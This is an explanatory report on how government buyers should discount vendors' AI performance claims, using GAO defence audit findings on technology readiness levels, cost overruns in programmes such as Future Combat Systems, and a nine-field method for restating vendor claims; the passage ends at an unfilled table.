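# How governments should discount vendor claims about AI that is not yet proven

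## Background: who claims what when a government buys AI

Governments get much of their artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies, and they often have to commit money before anyone has seen the product do the job in their own offices. At that point they have only a readiness claim, a seller's statement that a system can do a given job now or will by a given date. Defence buyers have long faced the question of how far to rely on such claims. Auditors have spent decades tracking defence programmes that depended on unproven technology, and AI buyers can learn a good deal from their findings.

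In one small purchase, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys supplies, software and office space for much of the US government, acquired software for tracking maintenance on buildings and equipment. The software came with a chatbot for customer-service questions, which GSA had not asked for. GSA officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, that the vendor offered it as an extra. The case is one of thirteen in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

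An agency in GSA's position has to decide whether it wants the tool, which questions its staff may trust it with, and what it would pay. It also has to decide what would count as failure, which is awkward when nobody wrote down a requirement to begin with. And it knows less than the seller. The seller picked the model, has seen it go wrong, and chooses what to put in the demonstration. The buyer sees the demonstration. (The ignorance runs the other way too. The seller has little idea how the agency's staff phrase their questions or how patchy its old repair records are, so it can be entirely sincere about its product and still be wrong about how the product will do there.)

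In a purchase like this, the vendor makes the claim. The programme office, the team inside the agency that needs the job done, writes the requirements and runs the budget. It may want the claim to be true as much as the vendor does, because its own plans depend on it. The contracting officer has the authority to sign the contract and change it. An independent tester, where there is one, tries the system out and answers to neither the vendor nor the programme office. For major US weapons, the tester is the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic testing and reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense. The auditor is GAO in the United States and the National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, in Britain. Auditors tend to arrive after the agency has spent the money, so their work helps the next buyer more than the one they audit.

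### The readiness scale

Defence auditors rate a technology's maturity with a technology readiness level (TRL), a score from 1 to 9. A researcher at NASA, the US space agency, devised the first version in 1974 with seven levels, and formal definitions followed in 1989. The Pentagon adopted readiness assessments in the 1990s, according to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), which also sets out the evidence required for each level. The right-hand column below follows an imaginary repair chatbot, roughly like the one GSA's vendor offered.

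| TRL | What someone has shown | The imaginary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Researchers publish evidence that a language model can answer questions about a text it has in front of it |
| 2 | A concept or application, on paper | A vendor writes up the idea of answering repair questions from equipment manuals |
| 3 | Proof of concept, by analysis and experiment | A script in the vendor's laboratory answers a few dozen questions about one boiler manual |
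| 4 | A component working in a laboratory | A stand-alone prototype copes with a full, representative set of manuals and old repair tickets |
| 5 | A component working in a relevant environment | The part that looks things up in the manuals runs against a simulated copy of the agency's ticket system |
| 6 | A prototype working in a relevant environment | The whole chatbot, close to its final form, answers testers' realistic questions on a copy of the agency's network |
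| 7 | A prototype working in an operational environment | Building managers at one site use it on live repair jobs, and the agency scores it against its requirements |
| 8 | The finished system, through test and demonstration | The final version passes the agency's tests across its whole range of buildings, users and questions |
| 9 | The finished system, in successful missions | Staff across the agency have used it for months, and the records show that it did the job |

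These scores are assigned in a review called a technology readiness assessment. The assessors first identify the critical technologies, which are the elements that are new or put to a new use and that the system needs to meet its requirements. They then look for evidence on each one. A level records what someone has already demonstrated and in what surroundings. GAO warns that the level does not measure the risk that a project will run late or over budget, although projects that start with low levels do tend to run late and over budget.

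Most audit findings depend on the step from TRL 6 to TRL 7, which is bigger than the wording suggests. A "relevant" environment reproduces the features of the real setting that the assessors think could make the technology fail. An "operational" environment is the real setting. A test at TRL 6 can therefore miss problems that the assessors didn't anticipate, and these start to appear at TRL 7. For a chatbot, they might include misspelt part numbers or a manager who asks about two boilers at once. GAO normally treats a technology as mature at TRL 7, but accepts TRL 6 where a test in the real setting is impractical, as in space. In its audits of product development, it counts anything short of that standard as immature.

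Two cautions apply to AI. First, GAO notes that a technology can be mature in one environment and less mature in another, so a chatbot at TRL 9 in a bank's call centre may be at 5 or 6 in a government boiler room. Second, the scale was developed around hardware. GAO lists software evidence for every level, but the top levels assume a finished product, and a vendor can replace the model behind a chatbot next month. Defence officials have not yet settled on a separate scale for software. The *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), a guide from the non-profit research organisation MITRE to moving new technology into military use, still lists the software readiness level as "coming soon".

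### Gates and tests

Readiness levels matter most at a gate, a decision point at which a programme must show specified evidence before it gets more money. The formal defence term is "milestone". GAO divides a programme into technology development, product development, production and operation, with a gate between each phase and the next, and it expects test reports and data at every gate. US law requires certain certifications before a major defence programme passes Milestone B, the decision to start product development. If a programme's technology falls short at a gate, GAO advises switching to a more mature alternative, talking to the users about relaxing the requirement, or continuing to mature the technology before committing to the product.

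The evidence at a gate comes from two kinds of test, and buyers get into trouble when they confuse them. In a developer's test, the people building the system check that its parts work together and meet the specification, under conditions they control. In an operational test, ordinary users work with the system under realistic conditions. A system can legitimately pass the developer's test and then fail the operational one because its users don't know how to use it as its builders do. Nearly all the scores that AI vendors publish come from developers' tests.

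An AI model can do well on cases that resemble the ones it learned from and badly on new ones, so a careful buyer also wants results on held-out data, meaning test cases the seller has never seen.

### The buying routes

The number of gates and tests a purchase goes through depends a good deal on the legal route the agency picks. Ordinary contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing. The agency will usually agree to a fixed price if it can say exactly what it wants, and otherwise may pay the contractor's costs. Agencies can also order from catalogues of approved vendors whose prices GSA has already negotiated. Ordinary contracts give the buyer the most protection and take the longest. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that an award can take two years, and that by then the agency is no longer buying innovation.

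Other transaction agreements are mostly exempt from those rules. Congress lets the Pentagon and certain other agencies use them, partly to attract companies that dislike the government's accounting rules and intellectual property terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. GAO sees this flexibility as a risk to accountability and transparency, since officials have to work out for themselves which protections to include.

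The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition is a route for prototyping or fielding a system within five years, with fewer formal reviews. It suits technology that is nearly ready, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies when they entered, according to a GAO finding that Army Times reported in *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026).

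Governments also buy off-the-shelf subscriptions, which is how many of their office workers now encounter AI. GSA's OneGov programme, launched in April 2025, negotiates government-wide terms with technology companies, and by August it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that more than 70% of staff at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, already use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Federal policy also favours such purchases. *OMB Issues Memo to Increase Commercial Procurement Across Federal Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, told agencies to buy more commercial products.

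When an agency buys an AI subscription, the product's wide use is probably enough evidence that it is ready for drafting emails. Deciding benefit claims is a new setting for the technology, so its readiness for that work is still an open question.

### How US agencies buy AI now

The best recent account of these purchases is GAO's April 2026 study, which includes GSA's chatbot. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions: four each at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three at VA and two at GSA. Its auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, along with the programme documents. They interviewed the officials in charge, as well as officials at the Department of Commerce, whose standards institute works on AI testing. By February 2026 the agencies had retired three of the 13 systems. GAO chose the 13 for variety, so the sample can't be used to estimate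 how often government AI is retired or fails.

Some purchases began with a need the agency had already identified. Others, like GSA's, began when a vendor offered a capability and the agency accepted it. According to GAO, starting from the agency's need takes longer but produces suitable contract terms, while starting from the vendor's offer brings in new capabilities quickly. But an agency that accepts a vendor's offer without adding AI-specific terms risks unexpected costs and model drift, a fall in accuracy over time as conditions change. Vendor claims are harder to discount in vendor-driven purchases because the agency has no requirement to compare them with.

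Agencies also mostly bought AI as a service, with the vendor running the system and continuously supplying its outputs. This weakens the defence analogy, because a tank stays much the same after delivery, while the buyer of a service relies on the vendor's future conduct as well as on the current technology. Officials running some of the most sophisticated systems in the sample told GAO that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms.

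All five agencies said they were short of experts, such as data scientists and software engineers, and the shortage causes problems early in a purchase. VA officials buying a system to help assess benefit claims struggled even to set the criteria for choosing between vendors. Buyers without this expertise can't easily tell whether a vendor's claim is well supported or just well worded. They also can't easily look up how earlier purchases went, because none of the four agencies whose purchases GAO studied required officials to record lessons from buying AI. Officials at all five agencies said they had had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

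The main federal rule on the subject is M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum that OMB's director, Russell Vought, signed on 3 April 2025. It replaced a memorandum from the previous administration and covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, 180 days after signing, as well as later renewals of older contracts. It exempts the intelligence agencies, AI that forms part of a national security system, and common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. The national security exemption excludes much military AI, so the rule applies mainly to buyers with less experience of unproven technology than the Pentagon has.

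The memorandum has two purposes that are slightly in tension. The first is to speed up the government's adoption of AI. In the announcement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption on bureaucracy and outdated procurement. The second is to have agencies "understand and assess vendor claims" before they award a contract. OMB tells them to seek demonstrations close to real working conditions and, when they run their own evaluations, to use data the vendor cannot access.

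GSA has since added an AI contract clause that its contracting officers could start using in October 2026. The clause lets the government run its own automated assessments of a language model and requires the contractor to report, within seven days, any material change that makes the model's performance materially worse (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

### What "discount" means

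Here, a discount is the amount by which a buyer lowers a claimed performance or probability of success, or raises a claimed cost or duration, before relying on the claim. It is separate from any price reduction. A vendor called (US)AI offered cheaper licences and pilots when it joined OneGov in October 2026 (Konkel 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*), but an agency would still have to decide how much to discount the vendor's claims about what the software would do.

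Discounting a vendor's claims corrects for predictable error and does not imply that the vendor is lying. GAO traces cost growth and delays in many programmes to overly optimistic assumptions about how a technology would mature, and it finds this optimism among government programme managers as well as developers. A buyer should therefore discount its own office's forecasts too.

Even honest claims will mislead a buyer who picks the best one. Suppose five vendors sell tools that are each right 80% of the time, and each vendor truthfully reports its score on 100 test cases of its own. Chance gives those scores a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so the highest of the five will average close to 85%. A buyer who chooses the top scorer and plans on 85% will get a tool that is right only 80% of the time.

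The right discount can also be close to zero, as when a vendor has run the same tool for a year in a similar office, on similar records, and lets the buyer see the logs.

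## What defence audits found when programmes relied on unproven technology

The Pentagon has often committed billions of dollars to a weapon while some of its technology was still a laboratory experiment or a paper study. Since 1999, US auditors have compared the results of those programmes with those of programmes that started from proven technology.

### The 1999 study of 23 technologies

GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) examined 23 technologies that had gone into a new product or come close to it. Four came from industry (three from the carmaker Ford, one from the satellite maker Hughes) and 19 from five weapons programmes, some troubled and some not. The auditors asked each technology's managers which technology readiness level (TRL) it had reached when it entered the product's design, and the answers ranged from TRL 2 to TRL 9. The auditors then looked at cost and schedule results for the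 four products that had been in development long enough to have them.

| Product | Readiness of key technologies at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter (Army) | TRL 5 for engine and rotor; TRL 3 for infrared sensor, helmet display and avionics | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition, or BAT (Army) | TRL 2 for the acoustic sensor; TRL 3 for four others | 88% | 62% |
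| Hughes HS-702 satellite | TRL 6 for the solar cells | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | TRL 8 for cruise control and voice controls | None | None |

BAT was a munition designed to find tanks by their noise. A contractor proposed it in 1985, Army leaders accepted the concept, and the programme began with little or no review by the Army's research organisations. At that point the acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies, and the Army did not build a prototype of it until more than six years later.

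The Comanche's infrared sensor and avionics were at TRL 3 when the Army launched the helicopter programme. The Army still rated them a moderate risk, because it required only that a research project be under way and on course to finish in time. About ten years later, neither had passed TRL 5. An AI buyer does much the same when it signs a contract in the autumn because the vendor has promised a feature for the spring release.

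The organisations that avoided this waited for the technology to mature. Ford kept its voice controls in its research group for over ten years and released them to a Jaguar team only at TRL 8. It brought a night-vision system to the same level but rejected it because it missed its cost target. The Marine Corps wanted an amphibious vehicle that needed a compact 2,700-horsepower engine. Navy researchers advised that the propulsion technology wasn't ready, so the programme's leaders delayed the launch from 1991 to 1995 while those researchers brought the engine to TRL 6.

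Four products are too few to estimate a rate, and two of them were civilian. GAO also chose the commercial firms because they were known for doing this well. Managers assigned the scores afterwards, when they knew the outcomes, so someone whose project had run years late may well have remembered the technology as less mature than it seemed at the time.

### Cost growth with and without mature technology

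Seven years later, the auditors had enough programmes to compare averages. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) covers 52 weapons programmes, worth about $850 billion in total, and measures how much development costs had grown since each programme's first full estimate. It counted a programme as mature if all its critical technologies had reached TRL 7 when development began. The Pentagon objected that its policy required only TRL 6, so the auditors repeated the comparison using that threshold.

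| Standard for a mature start | Share of programmes that met it | Cost growth, mature start | Cost growth, immature start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's: shown to work in the real setting (TRL 7) | 10% | 4.8% | 34.9% |
| The Pentagon's: shown to work in a relevant setting (TRL 6) | 23% | 18.8% | 34.6% |

The bottom row is at least as useful to a buyer as the top row, which most people who cite the study quote. Every programme that met the TRL 7 standard also met the TRL 6 one, so those that had reached only TRL 6 must have averaged well above 18.8% for the combined figure to be that high. If all the programmes were the same size, that average would be about 30%, much closer to the immature programmes than to the proven ones. On these numbers, most of the protection came from the last step, the trial in the real setting.

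The 4.8% average rests on about five programmes (10% of 52), so one more badly run programme could have changed it considerably. The averages are also weighted by cost, so large programmes count for more. GAO gives growth in unit cost both ways. With weighting, it was under 1% for programmes that started with mature technology and nearly 27% for those that started with immature technology. Without weighting, the figures were 2.8% and 19.8%. Programme offices rated their own technologies, and the auditors mostly did not check the ratings. This probably hides part of the effect, because when an office overrated its technology and the programme later overran, the overrun was counted in the mature group.

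One of the 1999 success stories, the Marine Corps' amphibious vehicle, had also become less of a success. By 2006 the estimated cost of each vehicle, since renamed the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, had risen by 35.9%. The programme had waited four years for a proven engine, but this did not protect it from other problems.

The 2006 audit also found that costs grew by 28.3% in total across 29 programmes that had finished development. Only 8.5 points of that growth had appeared by the critical design review, which usually comes about halfway through, and the other 19.7 came later. A buyer therefore learns little about a project's final cost from seeing that it is on budget at the midpoint.

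### Future Combat Systems

The Army described Future Combat Systems (FCS) as the greatest technology and integration challenge it had ever undertaken. It wanted to replace tanks, troop carriers and howitzers with a family of lighter vehicles, drones, sensors and missiles on a single network. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) explains that FCS would trade mass for information. Soldiers would need less armour because they would find and hit the enemy first. If the network fell short, crews would have much less protection in the lighter vehicles.

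The Army launched FCS in May 2003, before it had settled what the systems had to do. It listed 52 critical technologies, of which 42 were at TRL 5 or lower and none at TRL 7. In March 2006 GAO found that none of the 49 technologies then on the list had reached the level that the Pentagon's own policy recommends for starting a programme. The 2008 audit, which used ratings from July 2007, counted 44. After almost five years and $12 billion, two of them were at TRL 7: equipment for monitoring and treating casualties, and a guided artillery shell. The other 42 were not. (The two 42s are a coincidence.)

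The Army repeatedly pushed back its forecasts of when its critical technologies would be ready. In 2003 it expected all of them to reach TRL 6 by 2006. In September 2006 it expected 80% to get there by 2007. In 2007 the figure was 73%, and the Army now expected nearly all of them to be ready by 2009 and one more in 2010. Eight technologies were no more mature than when the programme began, and some had become less mature. The Army had rated one of them, a system for shooting down incoming rockets, at TRL 6 based on a design it did not end up choosing. The chosen design was at TRL 5.

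Relying on so many new technologies at once is itself a risk. If each of 44 technologies independently had a 95% chance of maturing on time, there would be only about a 10% chance that all of them would.

Software had the same trouble as hardware. The estimated amount of code for FCS rose from 32 million lines to 63 million and then to 95 million. The Army and Boeing, which managed the programme for it, attributed the last increase to operating-system code that earlier estimates had left out. The first two releases were 6% and 17% larger than planned. GAO examined five of the software packages, and four of the five developers said late requirements had forced them to redo work or defer features to later releases.

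The officers who would have to use FCS expected it to be at least as good as the existing force. Their expectation came from computer simulations, because most of the prototype vehicles would not exist until 2011. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, warned that such simulations almost certainly miss important parts of how real systems behave.

The Army estimated in 2008 that Future Combat Systems (FCS) would cost $160.9 billion, about the same as the year before. It had kept the estimate steady by cutting the number of systems from 18 to 14, and two independent estimates were still significantly higher. The Pentagon cancelled FCS in 2009, by which point the Army had expected to have spent $18 billion on it.

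FCS is a single, notorious case, but it has an advantage over the 1999 study. The auditors recorded the readiness levels each year while the programme was still running and its supporters still expected it to work, so hindsight can't have influenced the scores.

### The July 2026 assessment

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programmes that will together cost more than $2.4 trillion. Of the 40 programmes that entered the middle tier, the Pentagon's rapid route, 18 had immature technology when they entered, some at technology readiness level (TRL) 3 or 4. Of the eight programmes in GAO's comparison that are still on this route, seven still have immature technologies. The programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines started on the rapid route and has since moved to the ordinary one. The Air Force now expects a first capability 14 years after the programme started.

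The auditors partly blamed the rules. Under Pentagon policy, the route is not for programmes that mainly develop technology, but the policy sets no minimum readiness level, and 11 programmes joined without naming any critical technologies. The Pentagon has accepted a recommendation to require mature technology at entry, or to have programmes develop the immature parts separately.

By contrast, the F-15EX fighter's critical technologies were at TRL 7 or higher when it joined the route, and it reached full-rate production within five years. It is a fair example of a mature start, though a favourable one, because it is a new version of an aircraft that the Air Force has flown since the 1970s.

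Of the Pentagon's 75 largest conventional programmes, 43 have delivered a first usable capability, taking an average of 132 months (11 years) from the start. Another 17 haven't delivered yet but have a published date, and they plan to take an average of 149 months. Slow programmes are over-represented among those still unfinished, so the gap doesn't show that programmes are getting slower. The 149-month average is a forecast, and probably too low. Six programmes had missed their dates and not yet set new ones, and eight others had postponed tests or reviews that lead up to delivery without moving the delivery date.

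Officials from three programmes told GAO that these had ended or were about to end. The Army dropped the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, after more than seven years. The Navy cut the Constellation frigate from 20 ships to two after more than five years. The frigate's problem was an unstable design, which no readiness score for a single technology would have caught.

The third was the Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX), the ground system for controlling GPS satellites. In late 2025, after more than 13 years and more than $7 billion in spending, the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended that the Pentagon cancel it. The Pentagon had not decided by March 2026, but Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Spent Decades and Billions Hardening GPS* (2026) reports that it has since cancelled the programme, and puts the cost at $6.27 billion. RNTF's *OCX Replacement, Reviving R-GPS* (2026),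 from a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, also treats the programme as over. According to DefenseScoop's *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract* (2026), the Space Force now hopes to award the next contract for sustaining the GPS control system in mid-2028.

OCX is the case closest to an AI purchase because so much of it was software. In 2019 GAO found that its developers were not incorporating user feedback, and that the list of unresolved problems was growing as a result.

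### Why honest claims run high

The claims behind these overruns come out of a series of contests, and a cautious claim tends to lose each one.

Eleven months after the US Army's Future Combat Systems (FCS) programme began, the analyst John Pike said in *Report: Army Future Combat in Peril, Generals Knew All Along* (2004) that many big defence and space programmes of the previous decade had come out of intense competition and had promised unrealistic savings. In the same article, Eric Miller of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight predicted that FCS would cost more than forecast and deliver fewer systems, and both had happened by 2007.

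Picking the cheapest of several honest bids misleads a buyer just as picking the top test score does. Suppose a system will really cost $100 million, and four bidders each make an unbiased estimate with a typical error (one standard deviation) of $15 million. The lowest of the four will average about $85 million, so a buyer who takes it should expect an overrun of about 18%. Now suppose that nobody has built anything like the system before, and the typical error is $30 million. The lowest estimate will average about $69 million, and the expected overrun is about 45%. Unproven technology makes the winning bid more misleading because the estimates vary more. A wise bidder would raise its price to allow for this, but the higher bid loses the contest. Where the government has agreed to pay the contractor's costs, a bidder that makes no such allowance doesn't suffer much for it.

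Programme sponsors inside government need a story that will attract money. In 1992 the Air Force began work on the airborne laser, which was meant to shoot down missiles from a converted Boeing 747. It was a planned eight-year research project to prove the laser before anyone designed a weapon around it. Some years it needed close to $200 million, a large share of the research budget. In 1996 the Air Force turned it into a weapons programme, because weapons programmes could get that kind of money, although its two key technologies were only at technology readiness levels (TRL) 3 and 4. The project's retired manager told GAO that the change was necessary to make the work look real to its future users. The change brought in the funding, but ten years later only one of the laser's seven critical technologies was fully mature.

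Relying on unproven technology made sense for the people who did it, partly because weapons programmes had far more money than research projects. In 1999 the Pentagon's research organisations spread about $8 billion a year over several thousand projects, or less than $1 million each on average, while a typical weapons programme could draw several hundred million dollars a year. A manager who asked for an extra year to finish maturing a technology risked losing the next phase's funding and perhaps the whole programme. Few of the people who made the promises would still be there when the results came in, since by the Pentagon's averages an 11-year programme goes through four programme managers and seven Secretaries of Defense.

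GAO thought the most fundamental difference between the Pentagon and business was that the Pentagon keeps its customers after a disappointment, because they are its own armed forces. A carmaker knows that customers will walk away from a late or expensive car.

Britain has had the same experience under different rules. Bernard Gray, a businessman and former defence ministry adviser, reviewed military buying for the defence secretary in 2009. He found that the average programme cost about 40% more than its first estimate and took about 80% longer, a delay of around five years. He attributed much of this to the armed services' competition for a single budget, because a service can fit more equipment into the plan by underestimating its cost.

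AI purchases involve all of these contests. The vendor's sales team wants the contract, the programme office wants its budget line, and the official who promised the minister a modern service wants both to be right.

### Is immaturity the cause?

The difficulty of the programmes could also explain the results of these comparisons, since ambitious programmes tend to be both immature and hard. The Army wanted a Comanche that was light, cheap and able to see at night in bad weather, which required both unproven technology and difficult engineering. Proven sensors would have removed only some of the trouble. In a note to its figures, GAO says that changes to the Comanche's scope, funding and pace also added to the overrun. The F-15EX doesn't separate the two explanations either, because it was both mature and comparatively easy.

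The best answer to this objection comes from inside single programmes. The Comanche's engine and rotor, at TRL 5, shared a budget, a customer and a set of political troubles with its sensor and avionics, at TRL 3. The engine and rotor gave less trouble and added little to the overrun. The BAT programme is informative in another way. Its contractor first offered a navigation unit that was already in production for other weapons, then swapped in a newer type after the programme had started. The programme manager asked an Army research centre to assess the new unit, the centre judged it unready, and the programme eventually went back to an existing one. The same munition could use either part, so the immaturity there was a choice and the job did not require it. (It is also a warning about letting a vendor change components after the award.)

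Selection bias is harder to correct for. The auditors choose programmes that are expensive or that interest Congress, so they would rarely audit a small project that relied on unproven technology and succeeded. The audits therefore probably overstate how often relying on such technology fails, and the 34.9% is not a good estimate of the likely overrun on a small AI contract.

The audits also measure cost and time, but not the military value of the finished weapon. The F-22 fighter programme began in 1986 with immature avionics, which were still causing delays more than 12 years later. By 2006 the planned fleet had shrunk from 648 aircraft to 181, and the cost of each had risen by 189%. In the same audit, GAO wrote that American weapons "have no rival in superiority". Someone who cares mainly about winning air battles could judge that the F-22 was worth the risk. Every mature technology was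 also once immature, and someone had to fund its development. The Virginia-class submarine could adopt a new kind of periscope at TRL 9 only because the Pentagon's research agency had started work on it in 1988, before the submarine programme existed.

The evidence supports only a fairly narrow causal claim. When a buyer commits to a price and date for a complete system before anyone has shown its key technologies working in the real setting, the commitment itself makes problems more likely and more expensive, because a large team has to wait while the technology is invented. Industry experts told GAO that fixing a problem before product development begins costs about a tenth as much as fixing it afterwards, though this is an estimate, not a measurement. The audits don't show how much of the 30-point gap in cost growth comes from early commitment and how much from the difficulty of the projects.

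For many decisions, it doesn't matter how much of the gap low readiness causes. A buyer who only wants to know how far to trust a forecast needs a good predictor, and low readiness predicts trouble whatever the cause. The cause does matter to a buyer considering paying for another year of development before committing. That buyer is relying on low readiness being the cause, and should expect the extra year to close only part of the gap.

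### What AI software doesn't share with weapons

A weapon takes a decade to build, so the Pentagon has to commit to it before it exists. An AI product usually exists when the vendor offers it, and an agency can often try it that week, so the uncertainty is mostly about whether it will work on that agency's cases. AI procurement has no counterpart to the 132 months. The Comanche's avionics took ten years to advance two readiness levels, but an agency that finds an AI tool unready this year can reasonably look again in six months.

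Hardware is also expensive to correct once the design is fixed, whereas a software vendor can send every customer a repair, or a regression, overnight. The government also buys weapons in small numbers, so when an overrun leads it to buy fewer, the cost of each one rises further. According to GAO, the Air Force planned to buy five missile-warning satellites at about $816 million each and by 2006 expected to buy three at about $3.4 billion each. By contrast, one more user of an AI subscription costs the vendor very little.

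A vendor selling subscriptions at a fixed price absorbs its own development overruns, and the buyer may never hear of them. An exaggerated claim harms the buyer through wrong answers, staff time spent checking them, and losses on plans that assumed the tool would work. None of the audits measured these harms, so an agency can't use their percentages to work out how much to discount a vendor's accuracy claims.

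How much of the defence record applies depends largely on what the agency is buying. An office with a monthly subscription can walk away, like the carmaker's customers. An agency that commissions a custom system for deciding benefit claims, and shuts down the old one to make room for it, is much closer to the Army's position with FCS. The agency will also depend on other people's projects. FCS needed at least 50 separate programmes to deliver on time, and the Army never aligned their schedules. A benefits system has to work with the records database, the identity check and the payment system, none of which the AI vendor controls.

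FCS had the same problems with software. One of its slowest technologies to mature was a forerunner of today's AI, software meant to help soldiers pick out targets in sensor data. The Army rated it TRL 5 in both 2003 and 2007.

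## Restating the claim and assigning a readiness level

Suppose a vendor offers an emergency agency software that inspects aerial photographs for storm damage, and promises "95% accurate damage detection" in its brochure. The agency can't test or discount this claim, because the vendor hasn't said which photographs, which damage or which kind of accuracy it means. The agency first has to rewrite the claim so that a test could prove it wrong.

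The percentage most needs restating, because it doesn't show which mistakes the software makes. Suppose the storm seriously damages 500 of a county's 10,000 homes. Software that marks every home as undamaged is right about 9,500 of them, so it is 95% accurate but useless. Software that finds all 500 damaged homes but wrongly marks 500 undamaged ones as damaged is also 95% accurate, and the agency might find it very useful.

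### Nine fields to fill in

The right-hand column below is one way to rewrite the brochure's claim. The figures are invented.

| Field | What the brochure leaves open | The claim, restated |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Damage to what, and how bad? | Mark each home that has serious structural damage |
| Users | Who runs it? | The agency's own analysts, after one day of training |
| Conditions | Which places, storms and photographs? | Photographs from aircraft, taken within three days of a hurricane, in any county on the Gulf coast |
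| Measure | Accurate in what sense? | The share of seriously damaged homes that the software marks, and the share of its marks that are right, judged by inspectors' visits |
| Threshold | How good is good enough? | At least 90% and 75% respectively, in every county and not just on average |
| Human supervision | How much of the result is people's work? | The scores count the software's marks before anyone corrects them; an analyst then checks each marked home for about a minute |
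| Model version | Which product did the vendor test? | Version 4.2, with notice before any change |
| Price per use | What will a bad season cost? | $40 per 1,000 homes, including computing |
| Date | Does the ability exist now? | Hurricanes: today. Floods: promised by 1 June |

In the county above, software that just met the threshold would find 450 of the 500 damaged homes and wrongly mark 150 sound ones. An analyst would need about ten hours to check the 600 marks, and the agency would know to expect about 50 missed homes. (This software is 98% accurate, only three points better than software that finds nothing.)

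Leaving out some of these fields can lead to a bad purchase, even if they look fussy. The Army is developing the XM30, an infantry combat vehicle, and wants AI to help its crews with targeting. Officials told GAO that one proposal priced the licences at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year on top of the cost of the vehicles. The Army rejected it. The version field matters because a test score applies only to the version that was tested. Officials at GSA run the same tests on leading models over time, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

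A threshold should also account for the tools the agency already has. VA bought software to look for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses, then retired it in January 2023 because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Even a high absolute score would not have shown whether the improvement was worth that cost.

Filling in the date field often shows that one claim is really two. In the table, the hurricane claim is about a product the agency can try this week, while the flood claim is a prediction about what the vendor will be able to build. The two need separate readiness levels and separate discounts, but a salesperson can easily merge them by saying that the software "supports" both.

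Writing all this down takes time, and some officials have decided that speed mattered more. The Pentagon first funded Maven, which uses AI to pick out possible targets in imagery for people to assess, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as soon as possible. Officials later found that they couldn't hold vendors to the weekly deliveries they needed, and they are now adding metrics and performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. Maven continued despite its vague requirements, and its staff may have needed some experience with the tool before they knew what to ask for. An agency can therefore start with a rough restatement and revise it later. Even a rough one, which takes an afternoon to write, would have given Maven's officials a standard to hold their vendors to.

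The agency should then send the restated claim to the vendor and ask it to confirm or correct each line. The agency learns something useful if the vendor lowers 90% to 80% for wooded areas, or if it won't commit to any figure.

### The five steps of an assessment

The restated claim records what the seller promises, and a technology readiness assessment then establishes how much of it anyone has demonstrated. GAO's readiness guide has five steps: plan the assessment and pick the team, identify the critical technologies, assess them, write the report, and use the findings.

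The plan settles which definitions the team will use, what evidence it will accept for each level, and how it will handle disagreement. The team should agree on the evidence before anyone sees a demonstration, because a good demonstration is hard to forget. GAO recommends three to five experts from outside the programme, such as retirees or staff from laboratories, universities or other parts of the agency. This is partly because it has heard anecdotal reports of programme managers and developers influencing ratings under budget or schedule pressure. For software, the team should include a software engineer, and for AI it should also include someone who already does the job the AI is meant to do and knows which cases are difficult. If an agency cannot find enough independent AI experts, GAO suggests setting up a separate board to review the team's work.

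To identify the critical technologies, the team breaks the system into parts and asks two sets of questions about each. The technical questions are whether the part is new, modified or used in a new way, whether the buyer expects more of it than it has already done, whether it will work in a different environment, and whether it could interfere with other systems. The programme questions are whether its requirements are uncertain, whether it directly affects something the system has to do, and whether gaps in understanding of it could significantly affect cost, schedule or performance. A part goes on the initial list if at least one answer in each set is yes. In the damage software, the model that grades damage clearly qualifies. An ordinary map viewer for the results probably doesn't, and the team should record why it left the viewer off.

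Agencies can easily overlook a critical technology when it is familiar. GAO found that the Army had failed to identify all the critical technologies in the Crusader, a howitzer it was developing, and the Pentagon gave the Army's long experience with some of them as one reason. GAO also found that the Navy's 2015 assessment of the Columbia submarine, a $126 billion programme, had left out several critical technologies and so understated the risk. An agency buying a well-known chatbot could easily make the same mistake, because the product feels familiar even though the job is new.

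Some programmes skip the step. GAO found that 11 programmes had joined the rapid route without naming any critical technologies and had no plans at that point to name them later. The XM30 was one of those that eventually did. The Pentagon put the vehicle on the rapid route in 2018, and the Army identified its critical technologies seven years later. (The route's five-year period started only in 2021, when the Army first committed funds.) Several of them turned out to be immature, but until then the programme had no readiness scores and so did not have to explain any low ones.

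The third step is to assign readiness levels. GAO's team talks to the people who ran the tests and checks that the system they tested and the test conditions were close enough to the real system and its operating conditions. The middle column summarises the software evidence in GAO's guide, and the right-hand column applies it to the damage software.

| TRL | Software evidence | What to ask the damage-software vendor for |
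|---|---|---|
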